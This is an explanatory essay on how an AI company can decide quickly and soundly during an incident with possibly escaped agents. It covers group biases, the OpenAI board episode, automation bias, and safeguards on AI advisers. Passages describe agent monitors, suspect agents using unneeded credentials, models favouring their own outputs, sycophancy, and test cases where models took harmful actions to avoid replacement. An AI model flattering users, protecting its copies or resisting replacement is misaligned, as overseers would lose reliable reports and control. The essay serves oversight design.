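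The evidence for spoken deadlines is weaker. CREST's *Factors that affect command decision making* warns that people without a time limit feel less need to commit, and that a deadline can help agencies coordinate. But it notes that time pressure can keep people from building an accurate picture of the situation. The magazine *The Psychologist* suggests artificial deadlines to keep up urgency, though Alison and colleagues consider time limits hard to influence. The invented company already has real deadlines, so somebody only needs to say them aloud.

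In the interviews, police commanders seemed to gain confidence from keeping a written log, but fire and ambulance commanders found it impractical during an incident. A company can avoid this problem by having someone with no other job on the call keep the log. Nobody appears to have measured whether logs make decisions faster.

The expected-loss calculation implies choosing the least harmful option, which works only if people count doing nothing as an option with its own expected harm. Commanders in the exercise and the interviews often had a goal too vague to settle such a choice, and some referred to "save life" almost as a slogan. The company's statement of intent is more useful because it ranks protecting other people above protecting the company.

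Protecting people who make reasonable errors directly addresses their fear of blame. British police guidance says that reviewers should judge a risky decision by its quality, not its outcome. The commanders in the interviews still feared blame, so a written principle is probably not enough. There is little evidence on whether such protection makes people decide sooner.

Britain's emergency services also share a joint decision model with five steps: gather information, assess the risks and set a strategy, check powers and policies, identify options, then act and review. It has been national guidance since 2013, but the Manchester inquiry found that the services largely failed to work together as it required. There appears to be no controlled trial of the full model, but researchers have tested the Decision Controls checklist.

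The model's circular sequence of steps may even be a problem, because decision inertia consists of repeating a similar cycle without acting. Before they start, teams that use the model should set a time to stop deliberating and act.

### The invented team at 03:30

Suppose the automatic stop at 03:00 has failed in one data centre. Staff can stop the remaining agents only by disconnecting the whole site, which also runs the company's public chatbot. If nobody had answered the phone, the on-call engineer would already have disconnected the site. But the head of safety and both deputies are on the call and have been discussing whether to do it for fifteen minutes.

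Disconnecting the site until morning would cost $3 million. If the probability of danger is still 1%, leaving the agents running has an expected cost of $20 million. Disconnecting is clearly the less harmful choice, but it is also the one that customers will notice and somebody will have to explain. These signs would show that the team is stalling:

| Sign at 03:30 | Response |
|---|---|
| Nobody can say who is deciding | The head of safety says "I have the decision", or the first deputy does |
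| The same question comes up for the third time with no new facts | Ask which answer would change the choice and when it will arrive. If nobody knows, stop asking |
| People say "soon" or "in a bit" | Say "We decide at 03:35", and have someone call out the time |
| Each team is questioning its own staff, and nobody is talking to the other teams | Have one person from each team report in a single sentence |
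| The call turns to how an outage will look | Read out the promise to protect good-faith stops, and log the reasons for the decision |
| Someone wants to wait for the chief executive | Point out that a stop does not need the chief executive's approval |
| People privately doubt whether the engineer can do it | Confirm her in the job or replace her, out loud |
| Everyone thinks someone else has given the order | Name the person who will disconnect the site, and have them repeat the order |

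The row about the engineer comes from the interviews. Commanders who knew a colleague was unreliable gave that person another task, but those who were unsure kept being distracted by wondering whether they could rely on the colleague.

The manual shutdown due at 03:40 will fail if senior people on the call persuade the second on-call engineer to wait a few more minutes. Wanting more time to think is not a reason to cancel the shutdown.

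## Keep an urgent meeting from agreeing too soon

A call can stall, but the people on it can also agree too soon. Six tired people may agree within minutes because nobody has mentioned a fact that would have changed their minds.

### Why groups settle early

People in meetings mostly discuss what they all already know. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each. When every member read the full profiles, 83% of the 18 groups chose A.

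In another 38 groups, the researchers gave each member only some of the facts. Each read all four of A's bad points but only two of its eight good ones. Together the four members still had every fact, and the researchers had warned them that colleagues might know things they didn't. Only 18% of these groups chose A. In the groups whose partial information favoured B, support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it.

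Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because members can identify the best option only by combining what they know. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 such studies, Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups whose information was split among members were eight times less likely to find the best option than fully informed groups. *Quality of group decisions by board members*, which reports a similar experiment with company directors, cites the same analysis as showing that groups tend to stick with whatever most members preferred beforehand.

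Longer discussion doesn't necessarily help. In Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998), groups of three spent more time on facts they all knew beforehand, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed information that not all of them had. These were laboratory tasks with a known best answer and little at stake, so they are better evidence of how the problem arises than of how often it arises in an emergency.

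Time pressure makes early agreement more likely. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski calls the wish for a definite answer the "need for closure". People who are hurried or tired tend to seize on an early answer and stop looking. In experiments he published with Donna Webster in 1991, groups judged a dissenter more harshly when a deadline was near.

Members also defer to rank. In the 1950s E. Paul Torrance found that US bomber crews accepted a correct answer more readily from the pilot than from the gunner. Even people who speak up can be overruled, as Thiokol's engineers were on the Challenger teleconference.

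A group also does not reliably restrain its boldest members. *A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions*, which covers 33 articles, found that groups tend overall to take more risk than individuals, although five decades of separate studies had given mixed results.

### Groupthink and its critics

The best-known theory of bad group decisions is groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis set out in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He argued that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop judging the alternatives realistically. The risk grows when the group is isolated, under stress and led by someone who promotes a favourite option. Members then keep doubts to themselves, mistake silence for agreement, pressure dissenters and shield the leader from unwelcome facts.

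Parts of the theory have held up. Experiments by Matie Flowers (1977) and Carrie Leana (1985) found that groups considered fewer options when their leader pushed one. But neither supported a central claim of the theory, that close-knit groups do worse. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale found that when members held different clues to a crime, groups containing people who knew each other were more likely to name the culprit than groups of strangers.

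Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested the whole causal chain of groupthink theory in 1992 using historical accounts of government decisions. Faulty procedures and leadership predicted groupthink, but close ties and stress did not. An AI company should therefore worry more about how the leader runs the meeting than about whether members of its safety team are friends. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller objected in *Beyond Fiasco* (1993) that the theory's popularity came largely from vivid case studies, which researchers had picked because they ended in disaster.

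### Kennedy and Cuba

Two of Janis's main cases involved the same president and many of the same advisers. In April 1961, John F. Kennedy approved a CIA plan to land about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. Cuban forces defeated them within three days and captured more than 1,100. The CIA officials who designed the plan also presented and defended it in the meetings. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House adviser, objected in writing but said little aloud, and later reproached himself for staying quiet. Some advisers believed the exiles could escape to the mountains if the landing failed, but the mountains were about 80 miles away, beyond swamps.

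When the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, Kennedy waited six days before announcing a naval blockade. He stayed away from some of his advisers' meetings so that they would speak freely, and encouraged them to question matters outside their own departments. Separate groups wrote the cases for a blockade and an air strike, then criticised each other's papers.

Kennedy's secret recordings complicate this contrast. He gave his opinion on the first day, saying the United States would at least destroy the missiles. His brother Robert, who portrays himself as a voice of restraint in his memoir *Thirteen Days*, raised the idea of staging an incident to justify an invasion. The historian Sheldon Stern concludes from the tapes that the president was often more cautious than his advisers. On 27 October most of them opposed trading American missiles in Turkey for the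 Soviet ones. Kennedy consulted a smaller group and secretly offered the trade anyway, and most of the committee never knew.

The Bay of Pigs doesn't fit the theory neatly either. Roderick Kramer argued in 1998, from newly released records, that Kennedy's political calculations explained the decision better than pressure to agree did. The success in 1962 was also partly luck, because American officials greatly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba and did not know they had battlefield nuclear weapons. Still, six days gave Kennedy time to move from favoring an air strike to choosing a blockade, which he could escalate later if it failed.

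### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The four were chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and outside directors Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. By the following Tuesday they had agreed to take him back.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Two executives describe serious problems with Altman to the outside directors |
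| Following weeks | The directors discuss dismissing him, and Sutskever sends the other three a 52-page memo |
| Friday 17 November | The board dismisses Altman and removes Greg Brockman as its chair, and Brockman quits |
| The weekend | Executives warn that the company will collapse, and the board discusses a merger with Anthropic |
| Monday 20 November | Microsoft offers to hire Altman, and hundreds of employees threaten to leave |
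| Tuesday 21 November | The board agrees to rehire Altman |

In Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, Toner says the directors told almost nobody except their lawyers, because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) reports that Brockman, then the board's chair, did not know what the other directors were planning.

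Much of the evidence also came from one person. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever says he got most or all of his screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He believed what she told him and did not check it with several of the people the memo named, because it "didn't occur" to him to do so. He now calls second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

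The board had prepared even less for what would follow. Murati became interim chief executive, but Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she testified that, despite her criticisms, she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors to justify their decision more fully. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, testified that he never received a clear explanation, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, but within days he signed their petition for Altman's return because he feared the company would otherwise be destroyed.

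The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their authority and described their reasons accurately, but had moved on a shortened timetable without warning key stakeholders, investigating fully or letting Altman respond. It also found that they removed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or finances, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), Bret Taylor, the new chair, told reporters that the firm had also found that the old board acted in good faith.

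Toner and McCauley point out that OpenAI never released the full report. Two members of the new board, Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw the review. Toner says that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. She also says that many employees supported him because they feared retaliation or had heard that the company would otherwise be destroyed. Taylor replies that more than 95% of employees asked for Altman's return.

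At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a lawyer asked Sam Altman about former directors' accusations that he was dishonest. Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was unaware of the accusations (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case concerned OpenAI's shift towards profit, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

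They could have prepared better either way. The blog post *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* argues that during those weeks they could have written clear statements and asked the executives to go on the record. Asking the executives might have risked a leak, but the four could have drafted an explanation without that risk. They could also have safely spent twenty minutes together imagining that the dismissal had failed and asking why. Sutskever blames inexperience for what he calls a "rushed" process. The public accounts don't establish that groupthink was the cause, since they contain little about whether any of the four argued against dismissal.

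### What the remedies can do

The times below are rough estimates for a group of five or six:

| Remedy | Time needed | Three-hour window | Three-week window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private written judgements | 3 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Leader speaks last | None | Yes | Yes |
| Premortem | 3 to 10 minutes | Short version | Full version |
| Assigned devil's advocate | 5 minutes or more | Only if nobody really disagrees | Better to find a real dissenter |
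| Separate second group | Hours to days | No | Yes |

There is good evidence for having people write before they talk. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* summarises research in which people who tried to recall relevant facts before a meeting were more likely to mention facts that only they knew. But in 2010 Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found that people who learned their colleagues' preferences first paid less attention to the facts that followed. A chair should therefore collect everyone's judgement privately and have the facts read out before the judgements.

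Having the leader speak last takes no extra time, and the experiments by Flowers and Leana indirectly support the practice. It won't work if everyone already knows what the leader wants.

In a premortem, members imagine that the plan has failed and write down why. Gary Klein, who studied the fire commanders, popularised it. In a 2010 experiment, he and colleagues found that a premortem reduced people's confidence in a plan for a flu epidemic more than listing the plan's pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if people were overconfident, but the experiment didn't show that they made better decisions. The Decision Lab's *Guiding Effective Group Decision-Making Strategies* suggests ten minutes for a premortem, but this is a consultancy's rule of thumb.

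The evidence is mixed on devil's advocates, people assigned to argue against the group. David Schweiger and colleagues found in 1986 that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups seeking consensus, but their members were less satisfied. In 2001 experiments by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, people who faced real dissent considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more arguments for their own view.

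Assigning everyone a side may work better than assigning one critic. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found that groups following an advocacy procedure discussed more facts than groups left to talk freely, including both facts that every member already knew and facts that only some knew.

Real dissent doesn't always lead a group to the best option either. Stasser and Titus split some groups between B and C, hoping that the conflict would lead them to discover A, but it didn't. But Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in 2006 that disagreement improved decisions, even when nobody initially preferred the best option. In an urgent meeting, the chair should first ask whether anyone disagrees, and appoint a critic only if nobody does.

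A second group working separately gives the strongest protection against a shared mistake, if it has its own access to the evidence. Janis recommended this, but there is little direct evidence on how well it works in emergencies. If a release decision is three weeks away, a company could ask two teams to write separate recommendations and exchange them a week before the deadline.

### A 20-minute agenda

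None of this should delay the first stop. Suppose the on-call engineer ordered it at 02:10, so her authority expires at 06:10. The head of safety meets five reviewers at 05:40 to decide whether to keep the agents off until Monday or refer an early restart to the chief executive.

All five know that the outside server has a name like one of the test team's servers and that little data has left. Each also knows something worrying that the others don't. For example, one has found that no test was scheduled that night, and another has found that the agents used a password no test needs. If they discuss only what they all know, they may conclude that the alert was false.

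| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 05:40 | The head of safety says "I have the decision", then states the options, the deadline and the default, but no opinion |
| 05:42 | Each reviewer silently writes down the facts others may lack and a probability that the danger is real, and sends both to the note-keeper |
| 05:45 | Reviewers take about a minute each to report their facts, the most junior first. Nobody argues yet |
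| 05:51 | The note-keeper reads out the probabilities without names, and people give the best reasons for the highest and the lowest |
| 05:54 | Everyone imagines that it is Monday and the decision has gone badly, and writes down one cause. The note-keeper reads them out |
| 05:57 | Each reviewer privately answers whether the danger is real |
| 05:59 | The head of safety announces the decision and the reason, and the note-keeper records any dissent |

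Two votes for danger are still enough to keep the agents off, so the discussion doesn't need to produce agreement. If the meeting starts late, the head of safety should skip imagining the failure but still have people answer privately.

### Telling agreement from silence

Asking "Does anyone object?" is a poor way to find objections. Suppose three of the five reviewers privately think the danger is real, and each has a 40% chance of saying so without being asked individually. If they decide independently, there is a 22% chance that nobody speaks and a 65% chance that fewer than two do, so the two-vote rule would usually fail even though three people had the evidence to trigger it.

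The chair should ask each person by name to answer "agree", "disagree" or "don't know", and count silence as "don't know". Anyone who agrees should be able to give a reason other than that everyone else agrees, and name a fact that would change their mind.

The head of safety can also compare the private answers from 05:42 and 05:57. If a reviewer's estimate fell from 30% to 1%, the head of safety should ask everyone, without identifying the reviewer, which new fact justified so large a change. A good answer might be that someone found the server's owner. If nobody can name such a fact, the reviewer may have given in, and the head of safety should give the first estimate more weight.

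## Use AI systems as advisers with safeguards

The reviewers at 05:40 can share worrying facts only if someone has found them in the logs. Suppose the company's agents left 40,000 transcripts (records of what each agent did and wrote), and ten employees can each read one every three minutes. In the three-hour window they would read 600, or 1.5% of the total. If only one transcript shows how the agents got out, the employees will probably miss it. An AI system could search all 40,000 far more quickly, so the company has to decide beforehand how much weight to give its results.

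### AI systems already choose what people see

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's figures on how it monitors its AI agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. One automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. Another system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person. If one in a thousand of the others deserved human attention, people would miss about 100 important transcripts a week.

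At OpenAI, automated investigators decide whether an alert is serious enough to page staff, which starts the clock under the 30-minute rule. They examine the agent's tool use, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. In August OpenAI wrote that it expected models to "soon drive most security work", including defence against other models.

People also use models to produce evidence for slower decisions. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and the ratings could influence whether governments slow the automation of AI research.

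Advice from an AI system can fail because it is wrong, because it tells leaders what they want to hear, or because the system has a stake in the outcome. A safeguard against one of these problems may not protect against the others.

### When people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or its silence, without enough checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) by having students watch gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without the aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students took it about 65% of the time, even though reliable gauges contradicted the aid.

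Trained crews can make the same mistake with weapons. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the plane as an incoming missile. British investigators found that the operators had about a minute to decide and that their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The plane's identification signal had probably also failed. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot.

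The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot system worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust its software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack. But in 2003 Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, so even a very low error rate could get friendly aircrews killed. Firing was irreversible, but waiting could also have been fatal if the missile had been real. When a machine raises the alarm, an AI company has an easier choice because it can respond by pausing.

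More recent studies find the same bias, but weaker. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 assessments, AI advice changed their judgement about whether the proportion was above 25%. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make these harmful changes more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The sample was too small to be sure of either result.

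The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) adds that language models' fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible. People making an urgent decision will be short of time, and checking the AI system's advice will take effort.

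### How well people and AI work together

On average, people and AI systems working together have done worse than the better of the two working alone, even though each could in principle catch the other's mistakes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found a loss of 0.23 standard deviations, most of it from tasks that involved choosing between set options. People with AI help still did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations.

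The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same method for three tasks, including these two:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule an AI system. If so, the company should worry most about relying on human oversight for the tasks its staff are worst at, such as judging the aims of a new model.

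Most of these experiments predate current systems, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared among the studies from 2022 and 2023. But the loss reappears in the newest evidence. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) examined 420 papers on generative AI and again found that people did better with AI than without it, by 0.53 standard deviations. Where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

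In the review, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it favours letting a model search the logs while people decide what to do about the results. AI agents carried out the review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so it may contain unnoticed errors.

### Language models in simulated crises

Leaders may want AI systems to advise them on what to do as well as help with searching. Researchers have tested such advice in simulated military crises, which, like an AI emergency, involve little time, incomplete information and options that are hard to reverse.

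*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, and varied the wording and the country the models were advising. Each model answered every version five times, with the options in random order. In the scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Adding sentences that stressed a threat to the country's survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike increased the rate for three of the eight models.

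All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. A leader who asked the same model again would often get different advice. The study used multiple-choice questions with no correct answers, so it measures consistency and tendencies rather than the quality of the advice.

Deadlines can also change how a model behaves. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters of those with one. No model chose to give way or withdraw. The sample was small, and the developers have since released newer models. Still, a company that tests an adviser only on unhurried questions may learn little about how it advises under a deadline.

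### Advice that leaders want to hear

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that a model's accuracy fell by up to 27 percentage points when a user suggested a wrong answer. Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants in their experiments trusted the flattering answers more and rated them more highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering.

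Companies still train models partly on what people approve of, so a model may favour the answer the user seems to want, though newer models may do this less. A chief executive who asks "Can you confirm that we can restart?" gives away the preferred answer. It would be better for the note-keeper to ask in one session which evidence points to danger and in another which evidence points to safety, without mentioning the launch in either. If the model's overall assessment depends on how the note-keeper asks, the head of safety should ignore that assessment and look only at the evidence.

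AI advice can be too persuasive even when people don't want to hear it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 written conversations. On British political issues, AI systems changed people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. In another experiment, AI raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did.

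The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they give. They wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When held to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive. Most of the effect had faded five to ten months later, but that is too late to help a team that has to decide within hours. The participants were members of the public discussing politics, so engineers reading logs may be harder to persuade. Limiting the adviser to 50 words per finding is still an easy precaution.

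### Whether a model has a stake in the outcome

The suspect agents run on the invented company's newest model. That model might be the obvious choice to investigate the incident, but it would be reviewing the work of its own copies.

Several studies from 2026 suggest that models rate their own work too highly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, and every model placed its own answer higher than outside models did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias also persisted under detailed scoring rules and, in two of the tests, grew with the length of the answer.

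Some of this apparent favouritism may be incompetence. A model that can't solve a problem may fail to see what is wrong with its own solution, but it might judge another model's solution just as badly. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) adjusted earlier results for this and found that only 51% of the examples remained statistically significant. Whatever the cause, the company has reason to avoid self-review, because a model that shares the agents' blind spots is a poor investigator.

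A model may prefer its own answers without trying to avoid being shut down. The evidence that models try to avoid shutdown comes mostly from artificial tests. *Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, where some took harmful actions to avoid being replaced. The tests deliberately left the models few other options, and the paper reported no such cases in real use. This is too little evidence to assume that an adviser will protect itself or other models, but it is enough reason not to give it the final say on whether it or they keep running.

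### The case for AI advice

Refusing AI advice has drawbacks too. People who read 600 of 40,000 transcripts will miss most of what happened, however good their judgement is. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar point about national security, arguing that models can process more data than people can, and do it faster. In OpenAI's September incident, most of the delay came after the automated alert.

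Models may also give useful advice about what to do next. The Decoder describes an Anthropic analysis of 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unproductive direction. Claude Mythos Preview suggested a better step in 64% of them, compared with 51% for a model released about six months earlier. Because Anthropic selected cases in which people had chosen badly, the figures don't measure how often the model would have suggested a worse step when they had chosen well.

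Forecasting allows a fairer comparison because predictions can be checked against what happened. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores people and models on the same kinds of questions. In October 2025 the best human forecasters had an average error score of 0.081 and the best model 0.101, where lower is better. The institute projected that models would catch up in about November 2026, with a wide margin of uncertainty. If that trend held, the best models are now about as good as the best human forecasters. But a model that forecasts elections well may still be bad at predicting what a new AI system will do, and an incident team has no record of past cases to score it on.

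### What each safeguard costs

**People should write down their own judgement before they see the AI's.** This takes about three minutes, like writing private judgements before a meeting. It shows who changed their mind, so the head of safety can ask why. It does not prevent automation bias, since the medical experts had made initial estimates and still abandoned 38 correct ones. It may also make some people cling to their first answer.

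**Using models from different developers** reduces the risk that a single blind spot will determine the decision. But *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which models favoured other models that behaved like them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that people and AI may also make the same mistakes if they rely on the same literature, data or assumptions.

Suppose an adviser misses 10% of dangers and raises a false alarm in 10% of safe cases. The table uses the invented company's figures: one alert in 100 is real, a four-hour stop costs $500,000 and a theft costs $2 billion.

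| When the company stops the agents | Expected loss per alert |
|---|---|
| After every alert | $0.5 million |
| Only if one adviser sees a danger | $2.1 million |
| If either of two independent advisers sees a danger | $0.3 million |
| If either of two advisers does, but they share one judgement half the time | $1.2 million |

Two advisers are much better than one, but using them to avoid stopping the agents is worthwhile only if they share a judgement in fewer than about 11% of cases. During an incident, nobody is likely to know how often they do. The company should therefore stop the agents whenever its own trigger occurs, and use the advisers to catch dangers that the trigger misses.

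Using a second developer's model also creates a security risk, because the logs may contain passwords and trade secrets. The company could avoid sending the logs to a competitor by running an open-weight model on its own computers, though that model may be less capable.

**Every finding should come with evidence that a person can check, not just an explanation.** In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations. Their 2026 analysis links explanations to better results than people achieve alone, but a persuasive explanation can still be wrong. With a link to the original log entry, an engineer can check the claim directly. Checking five findings at two minutes each takes ten minutes, or about five if two engineers divide the work.

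Outsiders need the same access. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the company's case. METR's criticisms included the size and wording of a staff survey and the way Anthropic had summarised its evidence. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor its key measurements.

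**An AI adviser may prompt a stop but not authorise a restart.** A hidden fault in the adviser weakens an all-clear far more than a warning. With the error rates above, an all-clear would lower the probability of danger to 0.11%, which is low enough to restart. But if there is a one-in-five chance that the adviser has a fault that causes it to clear every system, its all-clear would lower the probability only to 0.31%, which is too high. A warning would still raise the probability to about 8%, because an adviser with that fault would never give one.

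This rule slows restarts, and each extra hour of waiting for people to check the evidence costs the invented company about $125,000 in lost work. An adviser could also cause repeated false stops, so the company should review the adviser's warnings and replace it if too many are wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that the board of a government AI project approve "red lines" on AI systems' authority. A company's board could set such limits for restarts, so that a manager cannot give an AI system the power to approve them during a busy week.

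**The company needs a fallback in case it has to shut down the adviser.** If most of its security work depends on the newest model, stopping that model also disables the investigation. A rival's model may become unavailable too, as Fable 5 did within hours of the government's order. A sensible first fallback is an older model on separate computers, and the second is people working from the decision table. Keeping both ready means paying for spare computers and running some drills without AI.

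Drills also help people learn to recognize when an AI adviser is wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the studies behind the 2024 analysis and found tentative signs that human–AI combinations work better when people receive feedback on the results. After each drill, staff should see which warnings were real and which advice they were wrong to accept or reject.

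### Two advisers on Saturday morning

By 02:13 the on-call engineer has filled in her card and ordered the shutdown without consulting an AI system. She then asks two AI advisers, the company's previous model and another developer's open-weight model, to review the 40,000 transcripts. Neither adviser runs on the suspect model, and neither can send anything outside the company or change the logs.

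By 02:45 each model has returned five findings of no more than 50 words, with links to the log entries. The previous model's report concludes that the outside server belongs to the test team, and cites a guide to naming servers. Two engineers open the guide and find that the server's name fits the pattern but the server is not listed. The other model has found that the agents used a password no test needs, and the access log confirms it.

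The engineers pass on the password as a fact and the server's ownership as unknown. If the head of safety had seen only the first report, it might have looked like the specific explanation for the alert that the company requires to cancel the automatic stop at 03:00. Under the company's rules, an explanation from an AI system doesn't count until a person confirms it.

At 05:42 the five reviewers write down their own facts and probabilities before the note-keeper reads out the advisers' findings. The note-keeper leaves out both models' overall opinions on whether to restart. Only people's votes count under the two-vote rule, so two models that agree can't outvote a worried reviewer.

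Meanwhile, staff read 200 transcripts drawn at random from those that neither adviser flagged. At three minutes each, this takes ten people an hour. If 1% of the unflagged transcripts contained something important, the readers would have an 87% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one did, they would probably miss it, so finding nothing is not a reason to restart.

If the sample shows that the previous model also had access to the outside server, the engineers shut that model down too and discard its unchecked findings. They continue with the open-weight model and, if that also fails, with the people reading transcripts. The investigation slows down, but the agents stay off because the pause never depended on an AI system's advice.
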